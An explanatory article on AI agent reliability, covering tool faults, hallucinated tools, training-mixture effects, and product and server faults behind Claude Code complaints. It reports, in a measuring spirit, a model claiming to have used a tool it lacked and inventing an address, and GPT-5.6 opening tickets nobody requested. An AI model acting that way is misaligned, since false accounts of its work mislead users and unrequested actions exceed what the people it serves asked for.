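In some runs, Liu and colleagues replaced tools the agent needed with faulty ones, but always left at least one route to the answer. A faulty tool might return an error, return a wrong value without warning, or do a related but different job, such as looking up an order's status instead of a refund's. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9 per cent of tasks without these replacements. It solved about 30 per cent when only one route remained, and 11.4 per cent when that route was the longest.

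Of the three kinds of fault, silent wrong values lowered accuracy the most for all four models in this comparison. When faulty tools silently returned wrong values, 11.99 per cent of tool calls tried to use a value from an unreliable tool, compared with 9.67 per cent when the faulty tools returned errors. The gap is small, probably because every run also included other unreliable tools, whose descriptions contained warnings.

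Liu and colleagues found a much larger difference in what agents did straight after a faulty call. Agents passed on a wrong value that came without an error to a later call in 42.2 per cent of cases (55.9 per cent for GPT-5.4), but they never passed on an error message.

The zero isn't surprising, since "endpoint unavailable" looks nothing like an order number. But some of the wrong values should also have been easy to spot, such as a tool giving a refund's status as "tuna". A real fault might give "refunded", which an agent would find much harder to question. The test also rejected calls that used unreliable values, whereas a real shop's system might accept them.

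Even a correct result can mislead an agent. In Corecraft, a customer asked about graphics cards from Vortex Labs, which the database spelled "VortexLabs". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max searched for the name with a space, found nothing and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead. All three are 2025 models, but the example shows that a better model can sometimes catch a problem that produces no error message.

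### Tools that do not exist

Models sometimes call a tool they don't have, or claim to have used one. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to reason makes this more common. They wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. One version of the test provided no tools, and the other provided only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model should have admitted that it lacked the right tool. When asked to look up a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have, Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have done so and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville".

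Yin and colleagues then trained this small 2024 model on tool tasks by reinforcement learning, either with or without a thinking step before it acted:

| Training | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| With thinking | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The paper concludes that the increase in hallucination is most closely linked to the thinking step. However, the model trained with thinking also improved almost four times as much on the training tasks as the model trained without it. Each of those tasks came with suitable tools, so a model could score well by learning always to use one, and the model with thinking may have learned to do this more thoroughly. This can't be the full explanation, because training on school maths without tools also raised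 the hallucination rate.

On multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common benchmark, the same training with thinking raised the model's score from 13.6 to 23.5 per cent. A developer who looked only at this benchmark would have seen an improvement.

The effect is much smaller in large models. With no tools available, the standard version of Kimi K2 hallucinated on 1.0 per cent of requests and the thinking version on 4.4 per cent. For DeepSeek's large models, the rate rose from 10.8 per cent in V3 to 17.6 per cent in R1. These are open models from 2025 or earlier, and each test involved a single request, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current agent invents a tool during a long task. Post-training can also make tool use more reliable. Roig credits it for DeepSeek V3.1 scoring higher than V3, which has the same architecture.

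Telling the trained Qwen model not to use tools outside its list lowered its hallucination rate only from 90.2 to 87.5 per cent. Further training on examples of honest refusals and correct calls lowered the rate to 55.8 per cent, but the model's score on the tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Constrained decoding can prevent calls to nonexistent tools but not an invented street address, which is ordinary text.

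### When the calls are valid and the task still fails

If broken calls caused most failures, models that made fewer of them should complete more tasks. In PlanBench-XL, with no tools replaced, this is true only to a limited extent:

| Model | Tasks solved | Invalid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 2.9% |
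| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.1% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.9% | 3.9% |

More than half of GPT-5.4 Mini's tool calls were invalid, which is enough to explain its poor result. But Qwen3-14B had a lower rate of invalid calls than GPT-5.4 and still solved almost none of the tasks. Across all ten models in the study, the correlation between invalid calls and accuracy was −0.44, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

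Choosing the right tool was a bigger problem. For 78 per cent of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have brought it closer to the answer. Agents tended to use whatever tools their latest searches had returned. In the runs with faulty tools, Liu and colleagues told agents to keep going whenever they were about to stop with a wrong answer, but most models still gained less than five percentage points.

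Ritchie and colleagues argue that the typical failure changes as models improve. In Corecraft they gave agents 150 customer-support tasks, and even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40 per cent. Weaker models mostly failed at using tools and planning. Stronger models usually managed both, but lost track of facts or missed simple inferences. One task was to find tickets that staff should reclassify as returns. GPT-5 retrieved a message from a parent whose son had bought something without permission. The parent wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had just arrived, which makes the request a return, but GPT-5 didn't flag the ticket.

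Poor judgement can account for a larger share of a stronger model's failures even if its judgement is no worse, because a model that can't make the right tool calls fails before its judgement matters. Suppose a task requires both sound calls and sound judgement, and an agent independently gets each right 60 per cent of the time. It completes 36 of every 100 tasks, and bad calls account for 40 of the 64 failures. If it makes sound calls 98 per cent of the time and its judgement stays the same, it completes 59 tasks, and bad calls account for only two of the 41 failures. The agent still fails about as often as GPT-5.2 did in Corecraft.

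The study supports this explanation with examples but doesn't count the failures of each kind. It comes from Surge AI, the company that built Corecraft, and tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

A more recent test found that success can fall even as tool errors become rarer. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, on 711 business workflows in six fields. Toloka, a company that evaluates AI agents, ran each workflow five times and counted a run as a success only if the database ended in exactly the right state:

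| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 65.7% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Extra high | 66.2% | 62.2% | 59.5% |

The tool error rate fell by 11.7 to 16.6 percentage points. Nearly all of the drop came from the airline workflows, where GPT-5.5 had often called a customer-service tool in the wrong format and GPT-5.6 used the right one. But Sol's success rate rose only in manufacturing, so making fewer errors didn't raise it in airlines. One possible reason is that the rejected calls had done little harm, because GPT-5.5 received the errors and tried again.

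GPT-5.6 more often failed by doing too much. Toloka reviewed the 153 workflows in which the two generations' results differed most. Where GPT-5.6 did worse, two-thirds of the failures involved a wrong value in the database or an unnecessary action, such as a duplicate ticket. In the refund example, the agent might return the items correctly and then open a complaint the customer never asked for.

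Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July, so an unannounced change to OpenAI's service could explain some of the gap. The comparison also can't show that better tool calling caused the extra actions. It is still good evidence that a lower rate of tool errors doesn't guarantee more completed work.

Tests that grade only an agent's answer can miss this kind of failure. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026), a study of how agents use large tool libraries, describes one such test, MCP-Atlas. Its tasks typically need three to six calls, often to tools on several servers. It scores the final response against a list of claims, with partial credit, so an unwanted ticket would lower the score only if it changed the answer.

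## The view that serving every use costs reliability on rare ones

In Toloka's test, GPT-5.6 sometimes opened tickets that nobody had asked for. Unrequested action might help when a coding assistant notices a related bug, but in a shop it is a mistake. Perhaps many failures of general-purpose models arise this way. The same weights serve every product, and training mostly rewards behavior that suits common uses. Rare workflows could suffer from interference if that behavior is wrong for them. They could also suffer from neglect if the model sees too few examples to learn them well. More examples can fix neglect, but interference may call for separate models.

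### An average over a mixture

Training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to make a single number small. That number is an average over everything in the training mixture:

L(θ) = p₁L₁(θ) + p₂L₂(θ) + …

Here pᵢ is task i's share of the mixture, and Lᵢ is the model's loss, or error, on that task. A task with a tiny share hardly affects the total. Average test scores work the same way. If a workflow makes up 0.03 per cent of a test, raising its success rate from 40 to 90 per cent lifts the average by only 0.015 percentage points. A developer could get the same gain by raising the success rate by 0.05 percentage points on a use that makes up 30 per cent of the test.

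A toy case shows how badly this can turn out. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, w, and two tasks. The common task has a target of 1 and makes up 99 per cent of the mixture, while the rare task has a target of 0. With squared error, the average loss is

L(w) = 0.99(w − 1)² + 0.01w².

The average loss is smallest at w = 0.99, where it is 0.0099. That value is nearly perfect for the common task and almost as wrong as possible for the rare one. Ignoring the rare task completely, with w = 1, would raise the average loss only to 0.0100, so the average hardly depends on whether the model takes the rare task into account.

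Rebalancing the mixture doesn't fix this model, because the two tasks need different answers and the model can only give one. With equal shares, w settles at 0.5, which is badly wrong for both.

### When a model can tell the tasks apart

A large network is rarely in that position, because its input usually shows which task it has. If the toy model had two numbers and used one for each task, it could set them to 1 and 0 and get both tasks right, whatever each task's share.

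The model then learns the rare task more slowly. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.01, halving the error takes about 35 updates on the common task and about 3,500 on the rare one. Many training methods rescale the updates to each weight, which narrows this gap.

Weight decay, a standard technique that penalises large weights to help stop a model from memorising noise, can add a lasting bias. Suppose both tasks now have a target of 1, and each number w carries a penalty of 0.01w². The common task's number settles at 0.99 and the rare task's at 0.5, because the rare task's small share makes its errors count for less relative to the penalty. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 finding of a similar effect in language models, where weight decay affected rare tokens disproportionately and the overall training loss didn't reveal it.

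Larger models seem to learn rare tasks better. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes experiments that inserted an extra task into the training data at controlled frequencies. When the task was fairly common, larger models needed fewer examples but otherwise learned much as smaller ones did. At a frequency of about one in four million, or one example per training batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued to learn. This difference appeared even between models with the same overall language-modelling loss, so average loss is a poor guide to what a model has learned about rare tasks.

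The toy case may still apply when a rare task looks like a common one. An unusual workflow with its own tools and instructions is easy to recognise, but the refund with an expired coupon looks almost exactly like an ordinary return until the agent checks the coupon at step 7. If training has rewarded thousands of ordinary returns, the agent may promise the coupon back before making that check.

### Likely answers are easier

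The classic evidence that rarity matters comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which hypothesized that training on next-word prediction would affect how models perform even on tasks unrelated to prediction. For example, reversing a list of words has one correct answer, however odd it sounds. The paper predicted that models would still do better when the answer was a likely piece of text, and somewhat better when the question was. Experiments on the models of the time supported this.

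The effect is weaker in thinking models but still present. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, comparing common tasks with rarer variants, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Older models did much worse on at least some of the rare variants. o1-preview scored 100 per cent on ordinary acronyms and 99.9 per cent on the unusual ones, though it needed far more thinking for those.

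Because scores that close to perfect would hide any difference, McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview sorted them much more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy also still depended on how likely the answer was. On messages in a simple cipher, it ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely.

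Rarity thus seems to reduce reliability most when the task is already difficult. This is a concern for rare agent workflows, which are often long. But o1-preview is two years old, and sorting words is very different from processing refunds. In Koplow and colleagues' tests of 2026 models, running code also nearly eliminated failures on random rules, which suggests a simple remedy for tasks this mechanical.

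More recently, *Adam's Law* (2026) reports that models do better when a task uses common phrasing, in maths and translation among other tasks. The paper proves, under some assumptions, that common phrasings are easier for models to predict. It acknowledges that the link from predictability to better answers is a hypothesis based on experiments. Rare strings within a task can also cause problems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2025 finding that a mechanism models use to copy text works less well on rare tokens, although copying is the same operation for every token. This could affect an agent that handles refunds, because it constantly copies order numbers.

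### The same task in an unfamiliar form

If agents depend on familiar patterns, they should struggle when a task stays the same but its form changes. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested this on two agents, GPT-5-mini running in Codex and Kimi K2 running in OpenHands, an open-source harness. In some tests they changed only the instructions, by paraphrasing them, translating them into another language and back, or padding them with irrelevant text. In others they changed the environment but kept the task the same.

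Both agents coped fairly well with the changed instructions, getting the same pass or fail result in roughly 75 to 90 per cent of comparisons. They did worse when the environment changed. In one test on software repairs, the agents had to fetch the bug report from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. Kimi K2's success rate fell to 25 per cent, although with a standard error of 16.5 points. It used its tools in similar proportions but a different order.

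In the most dramatic failure, Kimi K2's success rate dropped to 0.1 per cent when tool calls had to be in XML instead of the more common JSON (both are text formats for structured data). The model mismatched tags and left out brackets, although the same calls succeeded in JSON. Raj and colleagues attribute this to heavy training on JSON, which would make it a clear example of training for a common use reducing reliability on a rare one.

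These results have other possible explanations. Fetching a bug report adds a step, so that version of the task is harder as well as less familiar. The study didn't examine Kimi K2's training data, so the explanation for the XML failure is inferred from the pattern of errors and users' reports of similar problems. Because the study covers only two agents, each in its own harness, it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

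Rewording a request can also reduce accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that most leading models handled rephrased requests well in τ-bench's simulated shop and airline, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA's general research questions. The shop's tools and policy leave an agent few ways to proceed, whereas an agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may start a different web search and build on what it finds. The agents nearly always recovered from simulated tool errors and timeouts, but the tests didn't include a new version of a tool's interface or a rearranged document, which would be closer to the structural changes on which Kimi K2 failed.

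The kind of rewording also matters. *AgentDiff* (2026) uses ten language models on maths problems and research questions to compare changes in how a problem looks on the page with changes in the words that carry its content. For capable agents on tasks within their reach, changing the words disrupted the run more, by 10 percentage points. There was no such gap in the other cases.

Newer models remain sensitive to form, but the changes that hurt them most vary by task. *AgentPerturb* (2026) covers five of these models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. On one set of tasks, changing the written procedures did the most damage, and redundant information hurt more than other kinds of change. On another, nearly all the harm came from leaving out information about the user. An agent that loses accuracy when a fact is missing may be doing nothing wrong, since it has less to work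 with. Sensitivity to redundant information is harder to excuse, and a shop's policy manual probably contains plenty of redundancy.

None of these tests directly measures whether an agent has memorised common tools. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a cleaner method. It renames every tool, using either a synonym or a meaningless label such as "z1", and returns an error whenever the agent uses the old name. The goals and how the environment works stay the same. An agent that understands its tools should adapt, while one that has memorised particular names will keep getting errors.

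### Training on one use can damage others

Training a model on one kind of task can interfere with its performance on others. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes how Tencent trained the search agent for its Yuanbao assistant. The team first used reinforcement learning on search tasks alone. The model's average reward rose from 0.50 to 0.83 on questions that needed several searches, and it improved on the other four search tests. But its scores fell on 15 of 18 tests of coding, maths, science and logical reasoning. Many of the drops were small, though its score on one Chinese-language maths test fell by eight points.

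Tool training can improve some abilities and weaken others. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the Qwen3-8B base model on several sets of agent data. Most copies got better at school maths and other tests of reasoning, but all of them got worse on tests that depend more on knowledge, including MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Yin and colleagues found that training on school maths can also have a drawback, as it made a small model more likely to invent tool calls.

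However, these experiments show that narrow training damages broad ability, whereas the argument against general-purpose models is that training on many uses makes a model worse at each. If anything, the experiments are a reason to keep rare workflows in the training mixture, because the models forgot what they were no longer trained on. To test the argument, researchers have to compare one jointly trained model with separate specialists.

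### One model against several specialists

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*. They started from four small models with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights. For each, they used reinforcement learning to train three specialists, then trained a single model on all three domains at once. They did this for a mixed set of domains (maths, instruction following and database queries) and an agent set (household tasks, shopping and database queries).

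Their main measure is the share of the specialists' improvement that a single combined model achieves. If the specialists raise the total score from 40 to 60 and the combined model reaches 58, its share is 90 per cent. A share above 100 per cent means the combined model beat the specialists overall.

They also tested ways to merge finished specialists into one model. In distillation, a student model learns from the specialists, which act as teachers. The student can imitate recordings of the teachers' successful runs, a form of supervised fine-tuning. In on-policy distillation, it attempts tasks itself, and the relevant teacher scores each token it writes. That score is

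A = ln(teacher's probability for the token / student's probability for the token).

If the student gave a token a 20 per cent chance and the teacher gives it 60 per cent, A is ln 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 5 per cent, A is about −1.4 and training makes it less likely. This training should suit agents because it corrects the student in situations that the student's own mistakes created. A student that only imitates good runs may never learn what to do after a bad step. The method that needs the least compute skips training and combines the specialists' weights arithmetically.

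The results, as percentages of the specialists' improvement, were:

| Starting model | Domains | Joint training | Imitating recorded runs | On-policy distillation | Combining weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mixed | 92.3 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Agent | 101.9 | 98.3 | 96.8 | 88.3 |
| Ministral 3B | Mixed | 93.2 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Ministral 3B | Agent | 92.7 | 95.1 | 97.9 | 77.6 |
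| Qwen3.5-4B | Mixed | 103.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 101.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Agent | 102.6 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mixed | 102.3 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent | 100.3 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 |

Joint training lost at most about 8 per cent of the specialists' improvement, and none of it in the two largest models. This is good evidence that interference is small in these cases and shrinks as models grow. The figures above 100 are within the noise, so they don't show that joint training is better than specialising.

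These results are weaker evidence about the neglect of rare uses, because each domain made up a substantial share of the training mixture. The measure also adds up improvements over several tests, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another.

Small models do seem to run out of capacity. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained to imitate recorded runs from specialist models with 8 billion weights, it gained 99.3 per cent of their improvement on the agent domains but lost an average of 14.8 points on tests of other abilities. With on-policy distillation, it lost only 3.3 points on those tests but gained less of the improvement, 73.3 per cent.

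### Four teachers or one

The Yuanbao report seems to reach the opposite conclusion. After the search training had damaged the model's other abilities, the team trained four specialists in maths, coding, logical reasoning and science. It then continued the search training while using on-policy distillation to teach the model from all four. For comparison, it replaced the specialists with one general teacher trained across the same domains:

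| Test | Before search training | After search training | One general teacher | Four specialist teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's logical reasoning test | 37.16% | 33.95% | 40.35% | 46.90% |
| AutoCodeBench v2 (coding) | 68.94% | 67.74% | 69.94% | 74.15% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 62.00% | 59.00% | 70.00% | 66.33% |

The student taught by the four specialists did better on 16 of the 18 tests. Tencent concludes that one teacher can't guide a student equally well across such different fields.

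But the student was a single model in both cases. It learned from four specialists, kept most of its search skill and scored higher than it had at the start on 14 of the 18 general tests, so one set of weights could evidently hold all of these abilities. The comparison bears on how best to train a general model, and gives little reason to replace it with several specialised ones.

Specialising may not explain the gap. Tencent trained its specialists on problems of medium difficulty first and added the hardest ones later. When it dropped this ordering, the student taught by the four specialists scored 36.64 per cent on logical reasoning, lower than the student taught by the single general teacher. In that test, how well the teachers were trained apparently mattered more than how many there were.

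Tencent also tried joint reinforcement learning on search and general tasks without any teachers, which is close to Xie and colleagues' joint training, but the resulting model scored only 36.31 per cent on logical reasoning. The two studies used different models and tasks, and tuning may also help explain their different results. Tencent generally used the same training settings for every method, whereas Xie and colleagues tuned each distillation method separately. They found that changing the learning rate alone could shift a fine-tuned model's validation score by up to 11.3 points, more than the 6.55-point gap between Tencent's results with one teacher and with four. When they revisited four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had beaten imitation, better tuning and cleaner data reduced its advantage in all four.

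This affects computing time as well as credit. For Qwen3-8B on the mixed domains, on-policy distillation took 383 hours of processor time, while imitating recorded runs took 26 and reached about the same final accuracy.

### Practice on invented tools

The most direct way to address the neglect of rare workflows is to add them to the training data. Real ones are hard to collect because they involve private systems and an agent in training can't experiment on a shop's actual orders. Developers therefore build synthetic environments, which are simulated systems with working tools where an agent can practise.

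A common shortcut is to have a language model generate the tools and tasks, but these tend to resemble the most common examples in its training data. Shi and colleagues found that more than 75 per cent of the tools in three existing collections only looked things up. In over 90 per cent of the examples, the longest chain of dependent tool calls had at most two links. A method meant to broaden training can therefore reproduce the bias towards common tasks.

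To avoid this, they started from software people had written for real use. They collected 1,174 public repositories of tools for agents and had a language model rewrite each tool as a small program that could run without its original service. They kept only the programs that passed automatic tests, which left 9,488 tools from 707 repositories. About 4,200 of these had to be simplified versions.

Next they mapped which tools depend on one another's results and built tasks around long chains of dependent tools. They also wrote policies for each environment and included requests that the agent should refuse. A simulated customer then talked to an agent, and the researchers kept the runs that ended in the right state or, for tasks that only required looking things up, contained the right calls. This produced 6,718 examples averaging 5.5 tool calls each.

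Training the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on them worked well for so little data. Without thinking, the trained model completed 46.5 per cent of the tasks in a later version of τ-bench's simulated shop, compared with 38.6 per cent for Qwen's own general assistant of the same size.

However, synthetic environments may not cover much of the long tail. People publish tools in public repositories when they think others will find them useful, which is less likely for one shop's rule about expired coupons. The simplified versions were also easier than the real tools, with average difficulty falling from 3.1 to 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The argument for training on them therefore has to be that practice with thousands of unfamiliar tools makes an agent better at learning the next one from its description.

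### A variant for one product

A developer can instead accept some loss of breadth and train a variant for one product, but few products are as narrow as they look. People also ask a search assistant to write documents and solve problems, so Yuanbao needed its general abilities restored.

The usual way to preserve those abilities is to mix general examples into the specialised training. Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* that developers have to find the right proportions by trial and error, because the model forgets if it sees too few general examples and doesn't specialise if it sees too many. They studied variants for medical advice and role-playing, and used the original general model as one of the teachers to restore what each variant had lost.

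They also identify a weakness in on-policy distillation that matters for rare tasks. The teacher can score only what the student writes, and the student mostly writes things to which it already assigns a high probability, so the teacher rarely gets a chance to reinforce a correct action that the student almost never tries. Their remedy makes the student's choices more random and keeps the attempts that give the strongest positive signal. Together with a filter for unreliable corrections, this raised average general scores by 4.48 per cent in role-playing and 7.86 per cent in medicine compared with standard distillation. But the student still practises only on the prompts it receives, so it gets no practice or feedback on expired coupons if no prompt involves one.

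A variant's faults can spread if its developer uses it to teach other models. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in areas such as chemistry and physics, then trained new models on the specialists' written answers. Specialists that had lost general ability tended to produce students that had lost it too, even though the students received none of the specialists' weights. The correlation between their profiles was 0.96. Limiting how far the specialist drifted from the original model helped preserve general ability in both.

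A variant for shops would also have rare cases. It might handle ordinary returns better than a general model, but a return with a gift card and an expired coupon would still be rare in its training. Another option is to use narrower agents that each handle one part of a task, which depends on engineering around the model.

### When one use helps another

The case for general models starts from the same mathematics. Suppose a training step on task A moves the weights a distance set by η, the step size, in the direction that reduces A's loss. The loss on task B then changes by approximately

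−η (g_A · g_B),

where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two losses, meaning the directions in which each loss rises fastest. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the step reduces both losses, which researchers call transfer. If they point in opposite directions, B gets worse. The toy model with one number can only produce interference, because its targets lie on opposite sides of w.

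Real tasks share many steps. An agent learns from ordinary returns how to check an order's status, read a policy, copy an identifier and wait for confirmation, all of which a rare refund also requires. It needs separate practice only for what makes the refund unusual. An agent trained only on rare refunds would have very few examples of the shared steps.

Several results are consistent with this view. In Xie and colleagues' study, training Qwen3-8B jointly on the three agent domains also raised its scores on maths, instruction following and knowledge by an average of 2.1 points. Across all the models and domains, however, joint training lowered scores on untrained tasks by 1.1 points. Yuanbao's search agent improved on three of its five search tests when it was trained on maths, code, logic and science alongside search, and scored slightly lower on the other two. In Shi and colleagues' experiments,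 training with tools that change records helped more than training with tools that only read them, and training with a mixture of both helped most. The mixture was also larger than either part, so some of that benefit may come from its size.

A general model can also beat a specialised one because it has had more training. When Shi and colleagues let the models think, Qwen's general 8-billion-weight assistant scored higher on all ten measures of agent performance than the version they had trained to use tools. In the simulated shop, it completed 43.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 36.8 per cent for the specialised version. Without thinking, the two were evenly matched overall. The researchers note that such assistants typically learn from far more agent data than the 7,000 or so examples used to train the specialised version. The comparison is therefore between a well-funded general model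 and a modest specialised one, which is roughly the choice many companies face.

Developers' own practice also suggests that merging experts into one model doesn't badly damage the result. Tu and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Omni as models whose makers trained separate experts and then distilled them into one generalist. Xie and colleagues add GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, which used on-policy distillation, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and the open model Step 3.5 Flash, which learned from recorded runs. Separate experts are convenient during development because one team can improve the maths expert without retraining everything else. If merging them did serious damage, these companies would have a strong reason to sell them separately. But a single model is also cheaper to run and easier to sell, so the practice doesn't prove that merging has no effect on reliability in rare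 tasks.

The mixture argument is mostly untested on frontier models. Developers of closed models publish little about what their training mixtures contain or in what proportions. McCoy and colleagues had to infer that o1's training probably included a lot of next-word prediction. Liu and colleagues at Kuaishou note that even for open models, the original training prompts are usually unavailable. An outsider who sees an agent mishandle an expired coupon can't tell whether such cases were missing from its training, whether training on other uses interfered with them, or whether the product's defaults suit most users but not this case. To find out, a developer would have to train copies of the same large model with different amounts of one rare workflow, keep the rest of the mixture fixed, and measure how consistently each copy completes that workflow.

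## The view that the product around the model is at fault

An agent can get worse even when its model's weights stay the same. The product around the model includes a system prompt, a default reasoning effort, rules about what stays in the history, and the servers that run the model. A company can change any of these after release, and some failures that users blame on the model come from such changes. Problems should appear first in long sessions, because a bad setting applies at every step and the agent builds on its earlier work.

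This explanation is easier to check than most, because a company can undo a change and see whether the problem goes away.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

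| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deletion of old thinking after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster return to an old session | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Scores fell 3 per cent on one evaluation |

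The changes also reached the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, but not the API, so they would not have affected a shop that ran its refund agent on its own harness.

Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort did slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks. A small average loss can include a large loss on long, difficult tasks, but Anthropic doesn't break its results down by task length, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

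Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The company now defaults to extra-high effort for Opus 4.7 and high effort for its other models. It says longer thinking generally gives better output. But the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs of 2025 models, so the best default probably depends on the task.

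The deletion bug damaged long runs most directly. Claude's thinking normally stays in the history, so the model can later see why it made an edit or a tool call. After an hour without activity, the stored computation for a session expires and the servers have to process the whole history again. Anthropic meant to shorten that history by deleting old thinking once. Because of the bug, after one idle hour the software kept only the latest block of thinking on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the software deleted even the thinking from the current piece of work.

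In the refund task, the agent would still have the payment record but not its own conclusion that the customer paid $100 rather than $120. It might look the payment up again or work from the wrong price. Claude Code's users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. A model that handles long histories badly can show the same symptoms, so users couldn't have told from these whether the product or the model was at fault.

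The third change was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Shorter remarks between calls may leave the agent with less to work from at later steps. Anthropic measured the drop but doesn't explain it. The 3 per cent drop was on one evaluation in a broader set, so it isn't an estimate of the average loss.

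Anthropic has an obvious interest in finding the fault outside its models, but an independent audit gives its account some support. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings are consistent with lower effort and missing thinking, though session files alone can't show which change was responsible.

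### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general decline.

Staff often used internal builds instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. One ran on the servers and affected only internal use. The other changed how Claude Code displays thinking and hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. The bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity, and few automated tests include a break that long. It got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. When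 given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

The word limits passed several weeks of testing because the evaluations were too narrow. Even a suitable evaluation can miss a 3 per cent loss if testers run it only once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software repairs. The overall scores of identical runs typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a three-point drop could easily be noise. Averaging four runs before the change and four after would halve that to about 1.1 points, enough for the drop to stand out from the noise.

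Anthropic now has more of its staff use the exact public build. It tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model with a broad set of evaluations, and removes lines one at a time to measure their effect. It also gives changes that might reduce intelligence a trial period and a gradual release. These measures address the causes fairly well, although a fault that occurs only after an unusual sequence of events could still reach users.

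### Faults on the servers

Anthropic had published a similar account seven months earlier. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes server faults, which did affect the API.

The first began on 5 August 2025, when the company's routing software sent 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a longer context window. A routine change in how the company spread requests across servers later raised the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

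Long runs are more exposed to such a fault because every step sends another request. If each request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of going wrong, a run of 100 requests would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one bad response. In fact the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so the fault can miss most runs but affect nearly every step of a few. The average over all requests would hardly change, but a few users would see the agent perform badly for a whole session.

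The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code. Either fault could stop a tool call from running.

The third was a compiler bug that surfaced after Anthropic changed how Claude selects its next token. The servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and it sometimes dropped the most probable one. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

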